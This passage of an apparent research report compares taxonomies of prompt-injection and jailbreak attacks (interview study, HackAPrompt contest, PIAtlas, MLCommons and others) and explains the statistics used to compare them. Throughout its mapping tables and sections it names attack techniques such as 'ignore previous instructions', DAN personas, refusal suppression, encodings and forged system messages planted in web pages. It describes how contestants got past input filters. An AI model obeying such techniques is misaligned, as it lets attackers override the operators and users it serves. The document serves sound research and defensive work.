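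*The Implementation in Context (ICON) Framework*, which compared two lists of the conditions that affect health services, recorded full agreement only when frequencies were similar, within 30%. This test is less useful for attacks than for interviews about health care, because the frequency of an attack in a collection depends heavily on how the collectors treated copies, such as the many variants of DAN. It is better to judge attack categories by meaning and examples, and to report frequencies separately.

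### Applying both codebooks to the same attacks

Two categories can have matching definitions but contain different attacks. A mapper would naturally pair Tensor Trust's "roleplay" with another codebook's role-play category, but that category would also include the talking-door attacks, which Tensor Trust counts separately. Because the talking-door attacks outnumber Tensor Trust's "roleplay" attacks, most of the attacks in the other codebook's category would fall outside Tensor Trust's category of the same name.

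The stronger test is therefore to apply both codebooks to the same attacks. The attacks should be new to both teams, because a codebook naturally fits the material its makers built it from. Each codebook should have its own coders, since someone who has just labelled an attack with one codebook will tend to look for the equivalent label in the other. The result is a table with a row for each category of A and a column for each category of B. Each cell holds the number of attacks that received both labels. If the codebooks divide the attacks in the same way, each row will have nearly all its attacks in one cell.

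This test requires coders to use a common unit, but the units in the seven strategy studies range from a passage of an interview to a whole conversation. If coders have only the text, they may be unable to apply categories that depend on what the attacker was thinking. A category also remains untested if no attack in the sample belongs to it, even if its definition closely matches one in the other taxonomy.

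#### What Cohen's kappa can show

Papers that introduce a codebook often report Cohen's kappa, and it is tempting to read a high value as support for the categories. Kappa compares two coders who apply the same codebook. It takes the share of attacks on which they agree, subtracts the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, and divides the result by the largest value it could have:

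κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each sort the same twelve attacks into three categories of four, and their results differ only in that two attacks from different categories have traded places. The coders agree on 10 of the 12 attacks, or 0.83. They would agree on 0.33 by chance, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.75.

A high kappa shows that people can follow a codebook's rules consistently, but not that they would have found the same categories on their own. For example, coders who sorted attacks by whether they contain an odd or even number of letters would reach a kappa of 1 if they counted correctly, even though nobody studying attacks would come up with those categories.

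Damianakis and Psounis had an AI model label attacks with their six classes. The first author then labelled 300 of the same attacks without seeing the model's answers. Across 1,800 yes-or-no decisions, one for each class and attack, the two agreed 97.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95. Because both used the same definitions and the same rules for borderline cases, their agreement is evidence that the rules are clear, but not that another team would have divided the attacks into the same six classes.

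Testing that would require teams to start from the same raw material without a codebook. A study of text from the COVID-19 pandemic, *Applying machine-learning to rapidly analyze large qualitative text datasets*, did something close to this. One team analysed the text by hand and the other with the help of a topic-finding program. Two researchers, one from each team, then compared the resulting codes using verdicts much like the four above. Yu's team could have made a similar comparison for jailbreaks using the separate drafts that preceded its merged codebook, but its published kappa comes from after the merge.

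Kappa also works only if both coders use the same set of labels, so it cannot directly compare two codebooks with different categories. Comparing them requires measures that ignore the labels and are based only on which attacks are grouped together.

### Twelve attacks, sorted twice

Codebook A sorts twelve attacks into three groups of four, with exactly one label for each attack. Codebook B keeps two of these groups and splits the third into two pairs.

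Jaccard overlap compares two categories by dividing the number of attacks that belong to both by the number that belong to at least one. Each group that B left whole scores 4/4, or 1, and the group that B divided scores 2/4, or 0.5, against each of its halves. The measure is easy to understand but does not correct for chance. Two labels that each apply to 97% of attacks, as Liu's "pretending" does, will have an overlap of at least 0.94 even if their definitions have nothing in common.

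The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares whole groupings by looking at pairs of attacks. Twelve attacks form 66 pairs. In codebook A, the two attacks share a group in 18 of these pairs. In codebook B, they share a group in 14 of those 18 and in no others. The codebooks therefore differ on four pairs and match on the other 62. The share of matching pairs, 62 of 66 or 0.94, is the plain Rand index.

Unrelated codebooks would agree about many pairs too, mainly because both keep most pairs apart. If someone shuffled the twelve attacks at random among groups of these sizes, the codebooks would agree about 0.63 of the pairs on average. ARI subtracts this amount and rescales, so that identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0:

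ARI = (0.94 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.84

Now suppose B sorts the attacks by an unrelated property, into four groups of three that each contain one attack from each of A's groups. For instance, A might sort by construction and B by where the attacker planted the text. No pair is together in both codebooks, but both keep the same 36 pairs apart, so the Rand index is still 0.545. Shuffling would have produced about 0.645, so this score is below chance even though it might look like moderate agreement. The ARI is (0.545 − 0.645) / (1 − 0.645), or about −0.28.

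The ARI is negative because B spreads each of A's groups perfectly evenly, which leaves fewer pairs together in both groupings than random shuffling would. This does not mean that the codebooks are opposites. The value is as low as −0.28 only because there are so few attacks. With 120 attacks divided in the same even way, ARI would be about −0.02.

#### Finer or merely different

Conditional entropy can show that B is a more detailed version of A, which ARI cannot do because it treats the two codebooks symmetrically. Conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about one label remains once the other is known. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When B only splits one of A's groups, an attack's B label determines its A label, so the entropy of A given B is zero. The split group contains a third of the attacks, and their A label leaves two equally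 likely B labels, so the entropy of B given A is a third of a bit.

When B sorts by the unrelated axis, knowing the B label does not help predict the A group. All three A groups remain equally likely, so the uncertainty stays at 1.58 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing an attack's label in one taxonomy reduces uncertainty about its label in the other. Groupings with many small categories score high by chance, because a category with only one or two attacks appears to predict the other label almost perfectly. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the average score of random groupings with the same category sizes, then rescaling so that identical groupings score 1. Random, independent groupings therefore average 0. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) point to these two fixed points as the main advantage of chance-adjusted measures.

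The table adds a third case, in which B has the same three groups as A except that one attack is in a different group.

| Measure | B splits one group into pairs | B sorts by an unrelated axis | B moves one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| ARI | 0.84 | −0.28 | 0.74 |
| AMI | 0.87 | −0.41 | 0.77 |
| Entropy of A given B (bits) | 0 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| Entropy of B given A (bits) | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.27 |

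ARI and AMI give fairly similar scores to the split and to the moved attack, although these are different kinds of disagreement. The entropies distinguish them. If only one entropy is zero, the codebooks differ only in that one is finer. If both are above zero, the codebooks conflict about where some attacks belong.

*Understanding partition comparison indices* (2019) breaks ARI down into its parts and shows that it also gives large categories most of the weight. This happens because ARI compares pairs of attacks, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a category's size. A category of 218 attacks, the size of the largest one in Yu's codebook, contains 23,653 pairs, while a category of ten contains 45. Two codebooks could therefore get a high ARI by agreeing about the copies of DAN and little else. Romano and colleagues recommend AMI over ARI when the categories are many,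 small and unequal, as they are in most detailed lists of attack techniques.

These numbers don't show which codebook is better. An ARI of 0.84 could equally mean that B found a real difference that A overlooked or that B drew a pointless distinction. Deciding between them would take outside evidence, for example that a defence stops one of the two pairs and not the other. Likewise, −0.28 could come from two excellent codebooks with different axes, or from one excellent codebook and one that sorts attacks by something irrelevant, such as the day of the week they arrived. There is also no general threshold for a good score. Damianakis and Psounis note that the often-quoted cutoffs for ARI, in which 0.80 counts as good, come from a single simulation study, and that the same value can mean different things for different numbers and sizes of categories.

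### Attacks with several labels

ARI and AMI require each attack to belong to exactly one category, but many real attacks combine techniques, and several codebooks allow any number of labels per attack.

When attacks have several labels, each distinct combination of labels can be treated as a separate category. Damianakis and Psounis applied this method to 4,663 attack templates and got 631 combinations, with an average of about seven templates each. Under this method, two attacks that share four techniques but differ in a fifth count as completely different. With so many small categories, the agreement score also depends heavily on the measure used. One automatic grouping of these templates scored 0.61 on mutual information without the correction for chance, 0.51 on adjusted mutual information (AMI) and 0.39 on the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

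Another option is to keep only each attack's main label. This makes the measures easy to calculate, but the coder has to decide which label is the main one, and two codebooks may seem to disagree only because their coders ranked the same two techniques differently.

Comparing individual categories is often more informative. For each pair of categories, one from A and one from B, the researcher calculates the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of attacks that carry both labels divided by the number that carry at least one. This keeps all the labels and shows where the codebooks agree, but it produces a large table instead of a single score. Labels that almost every attack carries need separate treatment because they overlap with everything. In the same 4,663 templates, the class for manipulating the instruction itself appears 99% of the time, so its overlap with any other very common label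 would mean little.

Researchers can also give partial credit for label sets that overlap. The first author and the AI model gave exactly the same set of technique labels to only 56% of the 300 attacks they both labelled. But they scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed labels against extra ones, because most of the sets differed by only a label or so. The 56% is a rough guide to what to expect when comparing two codebooks, since different codebooks are unlikely to produce identical sets more often than two careful applications of the same one. Researchers who compare codebooks should therefore first measure how closely two applications of each codebook agree.

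### Estimating what both lists missed

The overlap between two lists can also roughly indicate how many techniques neither team has found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that one team lists 30 techniques and another lists 20, and that 12 appear on both lists. Together the teams have found 30 + 20 − 12, or 38 techniques. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, which is 40%. If it was equally likely to find any technique, its 20 techniques should be about 40% of all there are, so the total is about 50. In general, with lists of n1 and n2 techniques and m shared ones,

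N = n1 × n2 / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

and about 12 techniques remain undiscovered.

The Jaccard overlap of these two lists is only 12/38, or 0.32. A low overlap can mean that both lists are incomplete rather than that they agree poorly. Two independent teams that each found part of a large set of techniques would be expected to produce lists like these.

The estimate depends on the lists being independent, which is usually doubtful for attack taxonomies. Suppose there are 100 techniques. Independent lists of 30 and 20 would share about six. If the second team had copied six more techniques from the first list while keeping its own list at 20, the lists would share 12. Because the formula divides by the overlap, this borrowing would lower the estimate from 100 to 50.

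Teams that have never read each other's work can produce the same error, because both will find the techniques that are famous or easy to discover and miss the obscure ones. Most of the seven strategy studies mention DAN, for instance, but that is very little evidence of how many rarer techniques they all missed. An estimate of 50 is therefore best treated as a minimum, unless there is reason to think the teams avoided each other's techniques. A team that set out to collect only unpublished techniques would share few with earlier lists, and the formula would then give too high a total.

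The estimate also depends on the crosswalk. A stricter mapper who accepted only 8 of the 12 matches would raise it from 50 to 75, and a looser one who accepted 15 would lower it to 40. The two lists must also have the same level of detail. The total number of techniques depends on how finely they are divided, so a list of 30 narrow techniques and a list of 20 broad ones have no common total to estimate.

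## The interview study and the competition taxonomy compared

The interview study and the contest taxonomy both came out in November 2023, and neither appears to derive from the other. Schulhoff and colleagues do not cite the interviews. The 2024 revision of the interview study does cite the contest, first in a question about whether the contest's single goal influenced the competitors' strategies, and later as one of several taxonomies published after the interviews. The contest ran in May and June 2023, after the interviews had ended, so no interviewee could have been describing a contest entry. The competitors could still have read what the interviewees posted online.

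Inie and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of the categories in other taxonomies overlap with theirs. None of their three examples comes from the competition taxonomy, so the claim is worth checking against it.

### The mapping

Both totals need adjusting before they can be compared. The 35 interview techniques include stop sequences twice, under two strategies, so there are 34 distinct techniques. The contest's 29 techniques come from a diagram that does not quite match the written definitions. Damianakis and Psounis note that the diagram includes "code injection", which is never defined, and omits prefix injection, which is. The text defines 27 techniques and then seven additional categories. Of those seven, two are distinctions (explicit or implicit instructions, direct or indirect injection) and two are Wei and colleagues' explanations of why jailbreaks work, so only three are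 techniques. Adding those three gives 30 defined contest techniques to compare.

In the table, a match is exact if both definitions cover the same attacks and the examples are of the same kind. It is partial if one category contains the other, or if an example of one would fit the other's definition. Otherwise, the match is marked as missing. These ratings compare only the interview study and the competition. The last column adds the closest of Liu and colleagues' ten patterns, as Damianakis and Psounis describe them. The mapping is this report's own. Neither research team has checked it, and no second mapper has repeated it.

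| Interview category | Interview technique | Closest contest technique | Verdict | Closest Liu pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Transformer translatable tokens (strings the model processes oddly) | Anomalous token | Exact | None |
| Language | Stop sequences (markers that make the user's text seem finished) | Separators | Exact | None |
| Language | Giving examples for the model to continue | Few-shot attack | Exact | None |
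| Language | Base64; ROT13 (two encodings) | Syntactic transformation (these and other encodings) | Partial | None |
| Language | SQL (asking for database code that contains the forbidden content) | Task deflection (disguising one task as another) | Partial | None |
| Language | Ignore previous instructions | Context ignoring | Partial | None |
| Language | Strong arm attack (announcing an administrator's override) | Special case (announcing an exception) | Partial | Sudo mode |
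| Language | iPython (having the model answer through a programming console) | None | Missing | Program execution |
| Language | Matrices; formal, servile and synonymous language; capitalizing | None | Missing | None |
| Rhetoric | Distraction (slipping the request in with unrelated material) | Distractor instructions; task deflection | Partial | Translation |
| Rhetoric | Escalating (asking for slightly more at each turn) | Virtualization (shifting the context over several prompts) | Partial | None |
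| Rhetoric | Reverse psychology (claiming to be doing the right thing) | None | Missing | Research experiment |
| Rhetoric | Identity characteristics; social hierarchies (naive questions that expose bias) | None | Missing | None |
| Possible worlds | Unreal computing (an imaginary computer); opposite world; scenarios | Cognitive hacking (using a role to create a context) | Partial | Sudo mode |
| Fictionalizing | Poetry; games; forum posts | Task deflection; style injection | Partial | None |
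| Fictionalizing | Goal hijacking (turning a story in a new direction) | Context switching | Partial | Text continuation |
| Fictionalizing | DAN; personas | Cognitive hacking | Partial | Character role play; simulate jailbreaking; superior model |
| Fictionalizing | Claiming authority | None | Missing | None |
| Stratagems | Perspective-shifting (asking what the model would say without a restriction) | Cognitive hacking | Partial | Simulate jailbreaking |
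| Stratagems | Regenerating the response; clean slate; changing temperature; asking for examples | None | Missing | None |

A shared name does not always mean a shared category, as goal hijacking shows. In the interview study, it is a technique for redirecting a narrative. Schulhoff's team uses the term for an aim, getting the model to print a target phrase, and renames the category to make that clear. The interview technique instead matches a contest category with a different name.

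The counts depend on the level of detail and on which list the comparison starts from.

| Starting from | Exact | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 interview categories | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| The 34 interview techniques | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| The 30 contest techniques | 3 | 13 | 14 |

At the broad level, an interview category matches a contest category if the contest category shares its defining idea. Language partly matches the contest's obfuscation category, and possible worlds and fictionalizing each partly match its cognitive hacking category. Rhetoric and stratagems match no contest category, although a few of their techniques have counterparts in the contest taxonomy.

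At the level of individual techniques, 59% of those in the interview study and 53% of those in the contest have at least a partial counterpart in the other taxonomy. The 14 contest techniques without a counterpart are simple and compound instructions, context continuation, refusal suppression, prefix injection, typos, translation, fill in the blank, text completion, payload splitting, variables, instruction repetition, recursive attacks and context overflow.

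The three exact matches are weaker evidence of independent agreement than they look. Both papers cite Watkins for odd tokens. The interview study's example is a post about something found after GPT-4's release, when the interviews had already ended, and the contest paper calls the attack theoretical. Giving a model examples to continue is a standard way of prompting it, so neither group was likely to miss it. Separators are the most interesting match, but Perez and Ribeiro had already tested delimiters in 2022, and their work is connected to both lists.

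Eight of Liu's ten patterns appear in the last column, all but assumed responsibility and logical reasoning. However, a short list of broad patterns is easy to match with categories in other lists. The contest team also drew on Liu's list, so a row where all three lists agree has at most two independent sources.

### Role play, disguise, overrides and constraints

Both taxonomies include role play and fiction, but they divide them differently. In the interview study, ten techniques across two of the five categories involve an invented world, a genre or a role. Five of these ten, along with perspective-shifting, map onto the contest's single category of cognitive hacking. Nothing in the contest taxonomy supports the interview study's boundary between possible worlds and fictionalizing. The contest's category came from Rao's paper, so even the broad agreement is not an independent finding.

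Encoded text is a better case. Both lists include Base64 and ROT13, but the match is only partial because the interview study counts each encoding as a technique, while the competition taxonomy groups them with leetspeak and Pig Latin. The interviewees wanted to get around a model's restrictions, whereas some contest levels filtered the input. Level 9 banned five letters and put a backslash before every character, and the winning team got through by writing mostly in Chinese. Disguising text helped against both kinds of obstacle, which suggests that the technique is not specific to one setting.

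Other forms of disguise match less well. The contest list includes typos, foreign languages and requests split into pieces, none of which are in the interview list. Inie's team explains its language category by comparing it to a person switching from English to Swahili, although none of its techniques consists of switching languages. Both studies mention translation, but an interviewee asked the model to translate something as a distraction, while the contest category covers attacks written in another language.

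Telling a model to ignore its instructions has almost the same name in both lists. The interview technique is broader because it includes commands that only announce a new instruction, which the contest would count as a special case. Ribeiro's connection to both lists also weakens the match. It is unclear how prominent the technique was in the contest, because the paper's text gives context ignoring as the most common attack after simple and compound instructions, but the caption of its chart gives context continuation. Liu's list doesn't include the technique, perhaps because its templates were written for ChatGPT itself, where no application had given the model other instructions to ignore.

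The competition taxonomy includes three constraints on the model's answer that do not recur in the interview study. Refusal suppression means forbidding the words that refusals tend to contain, prefix injection means dictating the opening of the answer, and style injection means demanding a style in which refusals are unlikely. All three come from Wei and colleagues. The only interview technique that comes close is asking for a poem or another genre, which could count as style injection.

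The competitors did constrain answers all the time, but for a different reason. They needed the exact target phrase and nothing else, and ChatGPT kept adding a full stop or more sentences. The taxonomy classifies a demand to leave out the full stop as a compound instruction. Context overflow, which was discovered in the contest, addressed the same problem. The second-placed team reported that the organisers had forgotten to set an output limit for ChatGPT in the official evaluator, though they had set one for the other models. That oversight may have made context overflow possible, which would help explain why no interviewee described a similar technique.

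### The missing persuasion category

Damianakis and Psounis observe that the contest taxonomy has no social-engineering class, while the interviews produced a category called rhetoric. The two overlap only partly. Damianakis and Psounis use "social engineering" to mean giving the model a reason to comply, such as authority, urgency or a worthy purpose, through a claim about the speaker or the real world. Of the rhetoric strategies, escalating and reverse psychology fit that description, but distraction and the questions that expose bias do not. Claiming authority also fits, but the interview study lists it under fictionalizing.

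The contest list has no category for persuasion. Of these three techniques, it has no counterpart for reverse psychology or claiming authority, and only a partial one, virtualization, for escalating. Damianakis and Psounis read virtualization as a persona that the attacker may combine with the "foot in the door", the sales tactic of starting with a small request.

#### Did the contest leave no room for persuasion?

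The task certainly discouraged it. Each entry was a single prompt, so a competitor could not build up a request over several turns. In nearly all levels, competitors had to elicit the same harmless phrase. The model had instructions to do something else, such as translate a sentence, but no moral objection that an attacker could argue against. Longer prompts also scored lower. In the organisers' example, a 500-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one) loses 5% of the maximum score. This penalty is small, but the leading teams were competing over single tokens. Most of the data, however, comes from a practice area where prompts did not count towards the ranking.

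Competitors still used persuasion. The winning team says it told the model that the phrase was the only acceptable output in an ethical hacking competition, a test or a puzzle, and that the slashes in the input were a deliberate and effective choice. These are reasons to comply, even if the final entry was mostly formatting. "Please" was among the 50 most common words in the contest, though it was significantly rarer in successful prompts. People say "please" out of habit, so the word count is weaker evidence of persuasion than the team's account.

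The stratagems missing from the competition taxonomy follow a similar pattern. The organisers scored entries with the temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, as low as possible, so regenerating an answer or raising the temperature could not help. But the third-placed team varied its outputs by adding and deleting single characters, and the winners asked ChatGPT and Claude for help. Both practices resemble stratagems from the interviews, but neither became a category.

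#### Did the sources or the coding leave it out?

The literature the contest team consulted already covered persuasion. Damianakis and Psounis classify Liu's "assumed responsibility" as social engineering, and they do the same with "research experiment" when the attacker presents the research as real. Rao and colleagues mention persuasion and promises when defining pragmatic techniques. They also define instruction repetition as repeating a request, perhaps with persuasive phrases, so that the attacker seems to plead or insist.

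Schulhoff's team adopted instruction repetition, with credit, but its definition mentions only the repetition. The team's example still includes pleading, since it uses the word "please" and tells the model how helpful it would be. The sources therefore cannot explain why the definition omits pleading. The team left it out when it settled on a single definition.

The coding could not recover persuasion as a category because GPT-4 sorted its sample of prompts by the finished descriptions. This method shows how often known techniques occur but is poorly suited to finding new ones. A persuasive prompt could also easily be classified as a compound instruction, which is any attack with two or more instructions. Schulhoff and colleagues say that almost all the attacks in their data fit this definition.

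The most likely reason persuasion is missing from the competition taxonomy is that the task made it less useful and the team's method obscured the persuasion that did occur. Someone could test this by open coding a sample of the contest prompts, which are public. Until then, its absence from the taxonomy is weak evidence against persuasion as a category.

The bias questions are a simpler case because they are meant to reveal prejudice in a model's answers, and the competition's organisers chose its target phrase partly to avoid harmful content.

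### How Rao and colleagues matched their own scheme

Rao and colleagues had already tried to match their five linguistic levels to five earlier taxonomies, and they also found few clean matches. Two of the taxonomies, by Greshake and colleagues and by Weidinger and colleagues, sort by intent, so they have no techniques to match. From a third, by Shen and colleagues, Rao's team placed the DAN variants under pragmatic techniques and most of the harms under a single intent, generating misaligned content.

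Wei and colleagues' techniques fall into all five levels. For example, prefix injection is morpho-syntactic and refusal suppression is semantic. Two techniques, style injection and poems, are classified as both orthographic and pragmatic.

The last taxonomy, a survey by Mozes and colleagues, has three broad approaches, and none of them corresponds one to one with a level:

- **Obfuscation** is mostly orthographic.
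- **Code injection** is mostly semantic but can be pragmatic.
- **Virtualization** is mostly the pragmatic technique of cognitive hacking.

Rao's team reports these difficulties openly, which makes the comparison more useful. The comparison also exposes a weak match in the interview study. Inie and colleagues call Rao's orthographic techniques comparable with their own language category, and both categories do include encodings such as Base64 and ROT13. But the language category also includes ignoring previous instructions and giving examples, and both are semantic under Rao's definitions, so the two categories differ on much besides encodings.

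### What another mapper might decide

A stricter mapper could reasonably dispute several matches in the table. Stop sequences include explicit end-of-text markers, while the contest's separators are dashes, equals signs and blank space, so that match might be only partial. Damianakis and Psounis treat cognitive hacking as giving the model a persona, and under that definition unreal computing, scenarios and perspective-shifting would no longer have a match. The strong arm attack asserts authority more than it announces an exception, and context switching is so broad that matching it with goal hijacking means little. With these changes, 2 of the 34 interview techniques would have an exact match, 13 would have a partial match and 19 would have none.

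A more generous mapper could count Base64, ROT13, ignoring previous instructions, escalating and personas as exact matches instead of partial ones. They might also find partial matches for four techniques that have none in the table. iPython could match the contest's code-like variables, and servile language and synonymous language could both match instruction repetition. Claiming authority could match cognitive hacking, since both involve a role. That would give 8 exact matches, 16 partial matches and 10 techniques with no match. Reasonable readings of the definitions can therefore put the share of interview techniques with some counterpart between 44% and 71%.

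The matches also depend on the grounds for comparison. The table matches distraction with distractor instructions because both add unrelated material. Damianakis and Psounis class distractor instructions mainly as obfuscation, since the extra tasks hide the real one. Someone who started from their classes might therefore look for a counterpart among the encodings and find none.

At the broad level, possible worlds and fictionalizing could be combined and counted as one exact match with cognitive hacking, instead of the two partial matches in the table of counts. Even with this more generous matching, reverse psychology (from the interviews) and prefix injection (from the contest) would have no counterpart in the other taxonomy.

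## What three large syntheses of 2026 show

Two lists of about thirty techniques each are a small basis for judging whether attack categories are real. Three syntheses published in 2026 draw on far more material. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February) presents a taxonomy for the industry consortium MLCommons. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, May) sorts the attacks described in 932 papers. PIAtlas (Damianakis and Psounis, October) is a taxonomy of prompt injections that maps 44 earlier schemes to its own categories.

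None of the 1,488 categories in those 44 schemes needed a class beyond the six in PIAtlas. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, and the other two syntheses have rather different top-level categories.

### PIAtlas and its six classes

Damianakis and Psounis began by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make the model comply, rather than by sorting attacks into groups. They describe how a model handles an instruction as six decisions: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against the instructions it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within its situation, and chooses the form of its response. They intend this as a simplified account of how models behave, not of the network's inner workings. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part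 defines one class of attack.

The table applies the classes to the library assistant that must not reveal how novels end. The request for the ending is the same in every row.

| Class | Part the attacker changes | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Tells the assistant to disregard its earlier rules |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Formats the request to look like a message from the library's own system |
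| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | Writes the request in cipher |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claims to be the head librarian |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Sets the request inside a play |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Demands that the reply open with agreement |

An attack that changes several parts belongs to several classes, so a play written in cipher is both scenario framing and obfuscation. The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class divides into techniques by a single criterion. For obfuscation, the criterion is mainly the layer of the text that the attacker alters, such as the characters, the language or the order of the pieces.

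Damianakis and Psounis give three reasons for having six classes. The six parts seem to cover everything an attacker can change once the request and the route of delivery are fixed. No class is redundant, because an attacker can change any one part and leave the other five alone. Six classes also give a useful level of detail, since finer divisions only describe how an attacker changes a part, and coarser ones merge parts that attackers change separately. They accept that other numbers could work. For example, merging social engineering with scenario framing would make sense, but the merged class would no longer distinguish the false head librarian from the play.

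Few taxonomies include this much argument for their number of classes. But Damianakis and Psounis were guided by attacks already documented in papers and public datasets as well as by theory, so they knew many of the attacks their classes would have to cover.

They also set conditions for adding a class. A new class must:

- work through a part of the text that no existing class covers;
- not fit into an existing class as a technique;
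- recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents;
- have a kind of defence aimed at it that differs from the defences against the other classes.

The third condition requires convergence between sources but doesn't test whether they are independent. Refusal suppression shows why such a test is needed. It is only a technique in PIAtlas, so the rule does not apply to it, but it appears in three public sources: the HackAPrompt list, the Rome taxonomy and NIST's guide. HackAPrompt took it from a paper by Wei and colleagues, and the Rome group also drew on that paper. NIST lists it beside two more techniques from the paper and uses the paper's two terms for why jailbreaks work, so the three sources probably count as only one independent source.

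### The crosswalk from 44 earlier schemes

Damianakis and Psounis looked for every taxonomy, standard and label scheme for prompt injections and jailbreaks published between 2022 and September 2026. They copied the categories of 44 of them word for word and checked whether each category fit a class in PIAtlas. Of the 1,488 categories, 779 fit at least one class. The other 709 describe something other than how an attack is constructed.

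The 44 schemes include all seven of the strategy studies, from the interviews to the Rome taxonomy. The main table covers 29 schemes, and the appendix covers the other 15, including the interview study. That study's categories, strategies and distinct techniques add up to 51 names. Damianakis and Psounis place 41 of these in at least one class and leave out ten, which are nearly all the stratagems and the questions meant to expose bias. Five of the six classes have a clear counterpart in the interviews. The sixth, output coercion, appears only as one possible reading of a name, such as "servile language". This fits the earlier finding that the interviewees described almost none of the contest's ways of constraining an answer.

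The crosswalk also contains evidence against convergence. Damianakis and Psounis found that every scheme covers construction to some extent, but no two divide it the same way. HackAPrompt lists 29 techniques, while the scheme behind the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark has five. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues puts most handwritten attacks into one category, "manual template".

Only 8 of the 29 schemes in the main table have a category for structural spoofing, in which an attack imitates a trusted source. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has one, but NIST and OWASP do not. Keeping only the classes found in most of the earlier taxonomies would have excluded it, although about three quarters of the sampled attacks from a contest against live defences used it. The category may be rare partly because many of the earlier schemes cover only jailbreaks typed into a chat.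 Structural spoofing probably matters more when a model reads emails, web pages and the output of other programs.

Structural spoofing has better support from disclosed incidents. The security company PromptArmor found an attack on Slack's AI assistant in which the planted text imitated a system error. HiddenLayer, another security company, attacked an AI agent called OpenClaw with a web page containing a forged message from the user. The firms and products were different, so the resemblance is less likely to come from a shared list. However, Damianakis and Psounis, not the firms, put both attacks in the same class.

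### A matrix built on 932 papers

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks took papers from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database. The papers date from the start of 2023 to the first half of 2026. An AI model extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks on models in use, leaving out attacks on their training. The team then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 groups.

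The merging was necessary because researchers name attacks inconsistently. GCG, an algorithm for finding a string of characters that makes a model comply, appears under 29 names across 376 papers, so two lists could both include it and still seem to disagree.

The team sorted the attack groups into a tree whose 507 leaves are the most specific categories. Of these, 316 are kinds of jailbreak, 47 are kinds of prompt injection and 77 are methods of generating attacks. The rest cover information disclosure, service disruption and interference with how a model generates text.

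The researchers designed the structure of this tree separately from the extraction of attacks from the 932 papers. The AI model then assigned most of the attack groups to the tree's leaves. Only 401 of the 507 leaves contain an attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 as placeholders for attacks that they knew from the security literature or thought possible, such as an injection hidden in a calendar invitation. The collection therefore shows how much published work fits into the tree, but not that another team would have built the same tree from the same papers.

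Iyer and colleagues also arranged the 507 leaves in a matrix of four targets by six techniques. The targets are bypassing safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information, and disrupting the service. They come from STRIDE, an established checklist of software security threats. The team defined each technique by the layer of defence it gets around.

| Technique | Defence that the attack gets around | Leaves |
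|---|---|---|
| Instructional | The order of priority among instructions | 110 |
| Persuasion and deception | Safety training | 122 |
| Obfuscation | Filters on the input | 132 |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that cover only text | 61 |
| Indirect injection | The boundary between trusted and untrusted sources | 49 |
| Model internals | The model's architecture and internal representations | 33 |

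The tree and the matrix can classify the same attack differently. For example, GCG is a method of generating attacks in the tree, but it is obfuscation in the matrix because the strings it produces get past input filters.

The matrix row for bypassing safety holds 377 of the 507 leaves, and five of the 24 cells are empty. Three of the empty cells are combinations that make sense but that the researchers did not find in the literature, while the other two would require an attack to get past two defences at once. The rows and columns are also not fully independent, since 45 of the 49 leaves for indirect injection are in the row for hijacking.

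About a fifth of newly reported attacks still add something to the tree, although Iyer and colleagues caution that this is only an apparent rate. The list of six techniques has not needed similar additions. This is weak evidence for the list, because the team chose the matrix to cover everything in the collection and says that other divisions are possible.

### The MLCommons jailbreak taxonomy

The MLCommons taxonomy has the narrower purpose of helping to choose attacks for a benchmark and justify the choice to auditors. Maple and colleagues therefore restricted it to single-prompt jailbreaks. They left out multi-turn attacks, indirect injections, and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering.

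More than 40 people contributed. They first decided what the taxonomy was for, what to classify, which evidence to use and when to stop revising. They then drafted a tree of prompt manipulations from the top down, refined it from the bottom up, and repeated both steps until the tree stabilised. The procedure also included a step for surprising attacks and, near the end, one for cleaning up names and definitions.

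Maple and colleagues required every prompt to belong to exactly one leaf of the MLCommons taxonomy, so that different organisations would classify the same prompt the same way. A coder could give a persona written in cipher two labels under PIAtlas, but would have to choose one under the MLCommons taxonomy.

The taxonomy's eight categories and 17 mechanisms fall into four families:

- **Perturbation:** changes to the wording or characters that keep the meaning, such as a paraphrase.
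- **Encoding abuse:** encodings, invisible characters, and wrappers such as blocks of code.
- **Overt carriers:** open attempts to override the rules, as well as personas and harmless-sounding pretexts.
- **Composition and ordering:** harmful requests that the attacker places inside harmless ones or splits into fragments.

Maple and colleagues kept this taxonomy for the October benchmark, whose attacks come from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Leon Derczynski, who co-wrote the interview study, also contributed to the February paper, so any resemblance between the MLCommons categories and those from the interviews may be partly due to him.

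### The three top levels side by side

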